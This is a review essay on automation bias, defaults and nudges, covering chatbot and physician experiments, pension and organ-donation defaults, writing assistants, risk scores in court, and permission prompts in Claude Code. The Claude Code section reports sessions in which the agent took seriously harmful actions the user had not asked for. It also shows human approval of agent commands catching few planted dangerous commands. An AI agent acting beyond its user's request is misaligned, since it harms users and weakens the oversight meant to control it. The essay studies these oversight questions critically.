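
Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a chatbot instead of a warning panel. They gave people seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

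People working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was set to be correct and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 80 percent of its wrong answers. Their average confidence was 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for the people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They treat AI as a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they consider it now as influential in decision making as the other two, which an experiment with seven puzzles can't establish. The 80 percent figure also exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure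 because it compares randomly assigned groups. Since the chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, people with access to it averaged about 51 percent, slightly better than those who worked alone.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Surprisingly, given the reviews' conclusions about time pressure, the limit didn't make people more deferential. When they consulted the chatbot, they accepted 72 percent of its wrong answers with the time limit and 75 percent without it. The limit mainly made them worse at solving puzzles. On a puzzle where nobody had the chatbot, accuracy was 33 percent with the limit and 47 percent without it.

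In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and they accepted slightly more of its correct ones. They may have checked more because they were paid for correct answers, but the feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

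With money and feedback, people became better at the puzzles in general, but the gap in accuracy between having no advice and having wrong advice did not shrink. On the puzzle without a chatbot, accuracy was 64 percent with money and feedback and 42 percent in the control group. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 46 percent with money and feedback and 31 percent in the control group.

Physicians are a more demanding test because they can weigh the chatbot's advice against their own expertise. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025 who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations,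 while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

The physicians given unaltered advice averaged 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20. Only half of the cases included erroneous advice, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

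But both groups had the chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Part of the 14-point difference is help that the second group didn't get, and we can't tell how the physicians would have done without the chatbot. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also doesn't show whether the course reduced their errors, because every participant had taken it.

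### People who ignore good advice

Relying too little on a decision aid can do just as much harm as relying on it too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so physicians would have done much better by handing in its answers.

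Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, and that some may have asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation, so it doesn't prove that physicians read good advice and rejected it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave summarize this work as showing that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's in structured tasks, a preference they described as algorithm appreciation.

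The two findings are compatible if people's reliance on an aid depends largely on whether they have seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affects trust and checking more strongly than a run of good performance does. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, while those who first saw its strengths relied on it too much. Over-reliance may persist partly because people don't notice when the aid fails. The students in the flight simulator met twelve failures each, but someone who follows a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge never discovers that it was wrong, and so has no reason to become averse to the aid.

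Sánchez suggests that the ease of checking also matters. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. When people can't tell good advice from bad, they may follow the bad and reject the good. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, though the maze experiments offer some support for it.

What people say about algorithms is a weaker guide to how much they rely on them. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labeled as AI-generated lower in quality than advice labeled as human, but relied on it anyway. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice when unsure.

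### Rare errors, real stakes and long experience

Experimenters plant many errors so that they have enough to analyze. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a screening program would tolerate. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If the software fails rarely enough, radiologists can find more cancers overall with it, even if its failures badly mislead them.

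Laboratory experiments measure how likely people are to follow an aid's planted errors. That chance could well be higher in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. But the total harm also depends on how often the aid fails, which the experimenter chooses in a laboratory study. If an aid is wrong in 30 percent of cases and people follow it in 80 percent of those, they make 24 errors per 100 cases by following it. If the aid is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, they make about 2 errors per 100 even if they follow every wrong recommendation.

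Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Shaw and Nave's participants could earn 20 cents per puzzle. With such low stakes, they may have checked less carefully than people would if a mistake could injure someone. But the pilots had strong professional reasons to be careful and still shut down the engine, though they knew they were in a simulator.

The participants also had little time to learn how the aid behaved. The students in the first flight experiment had two five-minute practice runs. Someone who uses a tool for years might learn where it tends to fail, or might lose some of the skill needed to notice its failures. A study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel, hints at such a loss of skill. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28 percent of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22 percent of the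 time afterwards. The study compared only three months on either side of the change, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

The biggest difference between the experiment and a courtroom may be that the students had gauges they knew to be correct, so following the monitor was a mistake whenever it contradicted a gauge. A judge who hears a recommendation to release and a worrying police report can't be sure that either is correct.

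## Experiments on defaults and suggestions in everyday choices

Experiments on everyday choices measure how much people's decisions change when someone changes the default, the option that applies if they do nothing, or the words a computer suggests next. Some of these studies cover real decisions by thousands of people. Researchers usually can't identify wrong answers, as Skitka's team could in the flight simulator, where participants had gauges to check suggestions against. The right amount for an employee to save for retirement, for example, depends on her income, her plans and her feelings about risk.

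It is harder to explain why a default shifts people's choices than to measure how much it does. Someone who keeps a preselected option may be avoiding filling out a form, trusting whoever selected it, or using it as the reference point for judging the alternatives.

### Pension plans

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k), which employees pay into from their wages. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared people hired before enrollment became automatic, who had to sign up themselves, with people hired afterward. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

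Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the employer had picked, although few of those hired earlier had chosen that combination. Some missed out on part of the employer's matching payment because they contributed too little.

Suppose an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes, up to 6 percent of her pay, and the default contribution is 3 percent. On a salary of $40,000, she gives up $600 a year in matching money by staying at the default. Avoiding half an hour of paperwork can't be worth that much to her. So if effort explains her behavior, she is probably putting the form off from week to week rather than deciding that the money isn't worth the trouble.

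Madrian and Shea attribute the result both to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. Their comparison shows that the default influenced employees' choices, but it can't easily show how much each cause contributed. If employees who had to fill in a form anyway still copied the default, that would be better evidence that they trusted it, because copying would save them no paperwork, though it might save them some thought.

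### Organ donation

Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. Consent was 42 percent when people had to opt in, 82 percent when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default.

*In the Literature* (2005), a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, calls this troubling because the wording of the question seems to matter more than what people want. The 79 percent figure allows a milder reading, that most people leaned toward donating when simply asked. The opt-out default raised that figure by about 3 points, while the opt-in default lowered it by 37. Physical effort can hardly explain the gap, since changing an answer in an online form takes very little. Having to think about their own death may deter people more than having to click.

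The article is better known for its chart of European countries, in which consent ranged from 4 to 28 percent in the four opt-in countries and from 86 to nearly 100 percent in the seven opt-out countries. Under an opt-out law, though, anyone who has never objected counts as consenting, so much of the difference comes from how each country classifies people who never stated a choice.

Many readers have misread the chart as showing how many organs people donated. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioral economist Dan Ariely telling his readers that similar countries have "very different levels of organ donations".

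Donation rates seem to be higher under opt-out laws, but by less than the chart suggests. Johnson and Goldstein's follow-up, *Defaults and donation decisions*, found a statistically significant difference in actual donations after controlling for other factors. (Its abstract credits the higher rates to "opt-in countries", evidently by mistake.) In *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020), Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and changes over time. They concluded that consent, donation and transplant rates are higher when the law presumes consent, but that the default is one of many influences.

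An active decision to donate organs may count for more than a presumed one when a patient dies. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England showing that organ recovery rates were 32 to 44 percentage points higher when a potential donor had registered. Registered donors may differ from other patients in many ways, including their families' views. But signing up is much stronger evidence of what a person wanted than never getting around to opting out.

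### How large the average effect is

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually report the effect of defaults as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) found an average of 0.68 in 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in choices, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no outcomes, the default made a difference of about 27 percentage points. The results varied a great deal, with 46 comparisons showing a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showing no clear effect, and two in which the default clearly backfired.

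Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves every option open, such as a reminder, a clearer label or a default. The average effect size was 0.43, corrected from the 0.45 first published, and defaults had one of the larger effects.

Researchers and journals tend to publish successes and not failures, which can inflate the average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that runs several models of this bias and gives most weight to those that fit best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

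| Analysis | Studies in the average | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.83 |
| Mertens and colleagues, before the correction to their data | Defaults | 0.62 | |
| Mertens and colleagues, corrected data | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Maier and colleagues, adjusted for publication bias | All nudges | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
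| Maier and colleagues, adjusted | Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues, adjusted, most precise result from each study | The same group | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.49 |

The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues is too strong when applied to defaults. They didn't analyze defaults separately, and the evidence for and against an average effect was almost evenly balanced for the group of nudges that includes them. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favored an effect by about three to one. The main analysis favored no average effect by 34 to one for nudges that only provide information.

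Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08 across all nudges. They still treated defaults as an exception to the claim in their title, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose own check had suggested, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing. But that team warned that their tests for missing studies could mislead when results vary so widely. None of these papers applied the stricter corrections to defaults alone, so the exception is plausible but not well tested.

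Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrections for publication bias. Of the estimates, 91 percent are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve and place its center near zero, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. Those results may exist, but it may instead be that most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. That would produce much the same pattern without many missing studies.

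This is a good objection to reading the near-zero average as proof that nudges don't work, but the replacement figures are less convincing. Replication Index calculates that the average among positive effects is still 0.26 in the model that Maier and colleagues used. The average of the positive half of a bell curve has to be positive even if the center is exactly zero, so the 0.26 mostly reflects how widely the effects vary.

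Some of that variation comes from how researchers measured the outcome. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, is from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days than on others. Many diners finished the whole dish and so got identical scores, which made the standard deviation very small and *d* very large. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. An average that combines such studies with pension enrollments is hard to interpret. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that such averages are meaningless with or without a correction. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies are an important issue.

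A newer synthesis hasn't settled the dispute. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the synthesis combined 14 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to almost zero after a correction for small studies. The review also reports that trials by two government "nudge units" changed behavior by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. That comparison is weak evidence about defaults, because the units had tested default changes in only one trial, which the main analysis excluded.

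A default will probably influence what people choose, and automatic pension enrollment shows that the effect can be large. But the 27-point average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular default, including a suggestion on a judge's screen.

### Effort or endorsement

Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to find out why some defaults work better than others. Two trained coders read each study and rated how strongly the default would have worked through each of three channels: endorsement (people see the default as a recommendation), endowment (people see it as the status quo), and ease (keeping it takes less effort than changing it).

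Defaults with higher ratings for endorsement or endowment had larger effects. The predicted effect was 0.64 standard deviations larger at the highest endorsement rating than at the lowest, a difference nearly as large as the average default effect. Ratings for ease made no detectable difference.

This is weak evidence against the convenience effect. The coders were judging what participants probably felt, and they agreed only moderately with each other about ease and endorsement. The estimate for ease is also too imprecise to rule out a difference of about half a standard deviation between the lowest and highest ratings. A better study would randomly vary how many clicks it takes to leave the same default, without changing who seems to recommend it.

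In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) looked more directly at the effort of thinking by varying how long people had to decide. Across four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a pooled analysis that added four pilots, they found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent.

That fits the idea that people rely on the default when thinking takes more effort. They may also believe the default is a recommendation, which can be sensible to follow in a hurry. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot study, by contrast, a 30-second limit didn't make people accept more wrong answers. This may be because the chatbot explained its answers, which made them tempting even to people with plenty of time.

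*Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which nudges worked about equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed them, and whether people decided automatically or deliberately. The nudges worked better, though, when people already favored the option. The organ donation experiment fits this, since most people given no default chose to donate. If the same is true of judges, a recommendation to release should most affect those already inclined to release.

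### Writing assistants

An autocomplete suggestion makes one continuation of a sentence slightly easier than the others. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether such suggestions can change opinions as well as text. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, those who wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant received suggestions that favored one side. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved toward the assistant's position. Earlier research on writing about social media also found that an opinionated language model affected both the text and the writers' later survey answers.

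Saved effort could explain what people wrote, because accepting a phrase is easier than composing one, but it can't directly explain their survey answers, which they gave after writing. People may have learned from good arguments in the suggestions, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did. Warnings about the AI's bias, before or after the writing, didn't prevent the shift, though they should have helped if people had changed their opinions only because they trusted the assistant to be neutral.

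The researchers think that people change their minds because they have, in effect, written the biased views themselves. On this account, a writer first accepts a phrase because it is handy, and later agrees with it because it is in her essay. Having some participants copy out the same sentences by hand would help show whether writing them is enough, or whether choosing to accept them matters.

These experiments point to a problem with relying on users to catch slanted suggestions. By the time a user rereads her text, the suggestions may already have changed the opinion she would judge it by. The experiments don't measure automation bias in the strict sense, because an opinion on a public issue isn't an error that other evidence could expose.

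### Approving what an AI agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Its original default was to ask permission before each action, and users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure has the same weakness as an acceptance rate in court. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for a piece of work, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts.

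General trust in Claude can't easily explain such a difference, since both kinds of request come from the same agent. A plan is a single request about what the user wants done. Permission prompts are often technical commands, and Anthropic estimates that users must decide on dozens or hundreds of them a day. At five seconds each, 200 prompts take about 17 minutes, so effort probably explains part of the difference. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, a reason that doesn't apply to a prompt to run a routine test. The 36-point gap therefore doesn't measure carelessness.

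Anthropic tested whether people would notice a bad command by having a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Rejecting 3 percent of prompts at random would have stopped only about 3 percent of these commands, so a few testers were presumably reading the prompts. Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode," blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

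The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would learning from a long run of harmless prompts to expect another. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

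The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in a special environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check beats human review. Even so, the 13.6 percent figure would need a very large correction to indicate a reliable safeguard.

Users' settings are clearer evidence about effort. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

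These people went to some trouble to leave a default. Keeping the default in a pension plan takes no work, and leaving it requires a form. In Claude Code, keeping the default meant answering prompts all day, while changing one setting stopped the prompts. A preference for less effort predicts that people will keep the pension default but leave the Claude Code one, whereas a general attachment to whatever is already in place predicts that they will keep both.

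In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses auto mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews code for other teams. Kai is a satisfied customer on a company website, so his experience can't be generalized to all users, but he behaves as the cost-benefit account predicts by checking when a mistake would affect more people.

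People can let an agent run without approving each step and still supervise it. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, tracked how users' supervision changed with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. But the rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent proceed and stepping in when something looks unusual.

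Growing trust is one explanation, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that people may be adjusting the product to suit a preference for independence. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The study can't show whether an individual came to trust Claude more, grew tired of the prompts, or found a better way to supervise it.

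In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It supported the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The testers' results are better evidence that the check catches more than people do, because the testers and the check reviewed the same commands.

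It isn't clear how far this applies to the personal agents that companies launched in 2026, which send email and make purchases for their users. These users have more reason than programmers to read each request, because a bad change to code can often be undone, while an email can't be recalled once the recipient has read it. They may also get only a few requests a day, in plain language, which would be much easier to check than hundreds of shell commands.

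## Simulated legal and official decisions

Experimenters can use court records to check participants' predictions against known outcomes, which most everyday choices lack. For example, a participant can read about a defendant whom a court released years ago and predict whether he got into trouble. Other experimenters invent cases in which the evidence clearly points one way, or ask participants to sentence a defendant. There is no correct sentence, but participants may still choose a different one when they see a score.

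### How far a score moves a prediction

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave each of 554 online workers in the United States short profiles of 25 real felony defendants. Participants estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant had missed court or been rearrested before trial, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some also saw the estimate of a risk model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the tools in use. The model had an AUC of 0.67.

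The experimenters measured the model's influence by comparing average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

Suppose a defendant's risk score is 50 percent, people who don't see the score estimate the risk at 30 percent, and people who see it estimate 42 percent. The second estimate is 12 of the 20 points closer to the score, so the influence is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, excluding defendants for whom the score and the unaided estimate nearly matched.

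Participants would have done better to rely on the model even more, though they already seemed to rely on it heavily. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their estimates scored 0.756 without the model and 0.786 with it, while the model alone scored 0.807. Only 24 percent of those who saw the model's scores did better than the model. Of the 156 people who described their method, the ten who said they had followed the model's score completely did best on average, and the nine who said they had ignored it did worst.

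The study's design partly explains why deferring to the model helped. The profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no information that the model lacked. They were also poor at judging when to defer. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the 25 cases they saw.

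*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) seems at first to show much less influence. Its 103 American participants, most of whom had served on a jury, saw 50 real cases from Broward County, Florida. For each case, they predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6 percent.

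But participants had already agreed with the program in 3,692 of those cases, so they had no reason to change. Of the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer in 340 (23 percent). In the other 50 changes, they abandoned an answer that the program shared. A yes-or-no question also misses changes in confidence, even large ones. Someone who goes from 80 to 55 percent sure of a new crime still answers yes. The results of the two experiments are therefore more similar than they look from the figures of 0.61 and 7.6 percent.

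The participants still made little use of the advice. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, although copying the program's answers would have raised it to 68 percent. One reason may be that they could see their first answer when they gave their second. Keeping that answer was easier than changing it, so if they wanted to save effort, that would have favored their own judgment over the program's.

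Participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues started out harsher than the program, disagreeing with it 1,149 times when it predicted no new crime but only 309 times when it predicted one. Seeing the advice reduced the first kind of disagreement by 18 percent and the second by 26 percent, so when participants disagreed, they were if anything more willing to move toward the harsher prediction. The researchers conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, because twice as many changes went in that direction, but this may reflect the larger number of initial disagreements.

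Two follow-up experiments tested ways to get people to use the advice more. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had actually done made no detectable difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Each version had only 20 participants, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, however, money and feedback together led people to reject more wrong answers.

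Paying people to agree with the program did change their behavior. In the stronger version, participants earned 10 pence for following the program, whether it was right or wrong. If they departed from it, they gained 20 pence when they were right and lost 50 when they were wrong. People in this group changed about 16 percent of their answers, and their accuracy reached 64.5 percent. The payment scheme is close to a cash version of the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which people lose more from a mistake when it goes against the recommendation. The added penalty seems to have helped here, as one would expect among people who had been giving too little weight to a program that predicted better than they did.

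### Altered scores and loaded dice

Accuracy can stay the same even when a score has a large influence. Another pair of experiments used COMPAS scores for 40 Broward County defendants. In the first, 225 online workers predicted whether defendants would commit new crimes. They were right 54 percent of the time without the score and 51 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time. A third group saw the score with a warning that such tools might wrongly classify minority offenders as high risk, but the warning made no significant difference to accuracy either.

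In the second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. Participants then gave their own ratings. For the same defendants, these averaged 3.9 in the group that saw lowered scores and 6.0 in the group that saw raised ones.

The researchers interpret this as anchoring, which is plausible. But the participants had no way of knowing that the scores were false, and anyone who thinks a COMPAS score is informative should adjust their rating toward it. The experiment shows that a false score can shift people's ratings a long way. To show that people give a number too much weight, an experimenter would need to use a number that obviously has nothing to do with the case.

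In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals threw a pair of dice and then sentenced a shoplifter in a written case. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that some participants always threw a low total and others a high one. The average sentence was about five months after a low throw and eight months after a high one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this experiment with several others that found anchoring among judges or jurors, and also cite an archival study that reported it. The evidence for anchoring therefore doesn't depend on the dice experiment alone. But studies that used other kinds of numbers don't replicate the dice procedure, so the three-month gap is best treated as the result of a single experiment.

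The dice result is unlikely to come from people saving effort, because nobody could have mistaken the roll for a recommended sentence. If anchoring is the cause, making it easier to disagree with a score would not remove the effect. The result is most relevant where a judge must choose a number, such as a prison term or a bail amount. It is less relevant to a recommendation to release someone, which gives the judge no number to adjust from.

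### Advice before or after a first judgment

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 150 people in Spain that tested whether judging a case before seeing advice protects people from wrong advice. Each participant read three invented criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

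One group saw the AI's rating first and either confirmed or modified it, then gave a personal judgment with the rating hidden. The other group did these steps in reverse. Participants could answer "high", "medium" or "low". In the case where the AI was wrong, they answered as follows.

| Group | Correct in personal judgment | Correct with the AI's rating on screen | Same as the AI | "Medium" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
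| AI's rating first | 37% | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| Personal judgment first | 66% | 43% | 14% | 43% |

(The last three columns all describe the step with the rating on screen.)

People who judged the case before seeing the AI's wrong rating did much better than those who saw it first. But once they saw it, the share who answered correctly fell from 66 to 43 percent, which was not significantly different from the other group's share. Few people in either group simply agreed with the AI. The most common response, or one tied for most common, was "medium", a compromise that Agudo and colleagues count as an error. It is a defensible answer for someone who has just watched the system get two cases right and doesn't know how often it fails.

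In a larger experiment, 260 Spanish speakers gave their personal judgment of nine cases with even clearer evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. The wrong rating shifted the averages by about 10 points, but most people stayed on the right side of the scale. Judging the case before seeing the rating again made little difference to how accurate people were once the rating was on screen. At that step, 31 percent of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 percent of the other group.

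When the AI was right, seeing its rating first helped people in the small experiment and made no significant difference in the large one. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct advice is less useful than it seems, but they chose cases that were easy to solve without help. Correct advice would help more where the evidence is ambiguous.

Other research on timing is somewhat more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a second experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicting pretrial risk were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's and then revised it. They also cite an experiment on choosing healthier meals, in which people who decided first followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions. Together with the mixed results on re-arrest predictions described earlier, these findings suggest that judging first preserves a person's independent view. Whether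 it also improves the final decision seems to depend on the task.

### When the same score affects people differently

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested judges instead of online workers. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), they recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience and sent each one a written drug case. The defendant was either relatively poor, a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, or relatively affluent, a computer technician with a degree. Half of the four versions included information from a risk assessment. The judges could choose probation, jail or prison. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the estimated probabilities that they chose jail or prison:

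| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Averaged over both defendants, the rate was about 53 percent with or without the risk information. An auditor who looked only at this average would have missed that the risk information reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly.

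The researchers think that judges first saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime, and that the risk information made them think about the future, where poverty looks like a reason to expect more crime. They came up with this explanation after seeing the reversal, which they hadn't predicted. With roughly 85 judges per version, each 15-point change is uncertain by itself, although the reversal as a whole is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers warn that the effect may be weaker in real courts, because they chose a moderate- to high-risk defendant in a case where either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence.

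The judges' beliefs about the defendant apparently affected how they interpreted the risk information. Automation bias in the usual sense can't explain these results, because if the judges had simply followed the information, it should have moved both sentences in the same direction.

Selective adherence is a related pattern, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group or person. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for it with decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias.

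This finding means only that labeling advice as an algorithm's did not give it more influence. People may still have relied too much on advice both with and without the label.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of the prediction's supposed source. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They suspect that a recent national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to the danger. The civil servants didn't show automation bias either.

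Green and Chen found a similar but smaller difference by race. When the model's estimate was lower than people's unaided estimates, it influenced them about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. This meant that participants raised their estimates by about 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. The evidence for that gap was only borderline when the researchers compared averages for each defendant.

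Participants also estimated a higher risk than the model did for 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white ones. Race had no significant effect on this once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' records and charges. People tended to add risk for prior convictions and missed court dates, which the model had already counted, and the Black defendants had more of both on average. Such double counting can widen a racial gap even if the person doing it ignores race.

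### How a courtroom differs

Most of these participants were not judges. Agudo and colleagues defend using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that judges' varied experience with such tools would have made the comparison less clear. But that experience is part of what one would want to study, and a half-hour online task can't reproduce it.

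The case summaries are also much tidier than a real file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory participants receive only relevant facts, in the same format each time, while judges deal with police reports, victim statements and a defendant's manner in court. Some of that material would help a judge catch a tool's mistake and some would distract her, so tidy summaries could either exaggerate or understate a score's influence.

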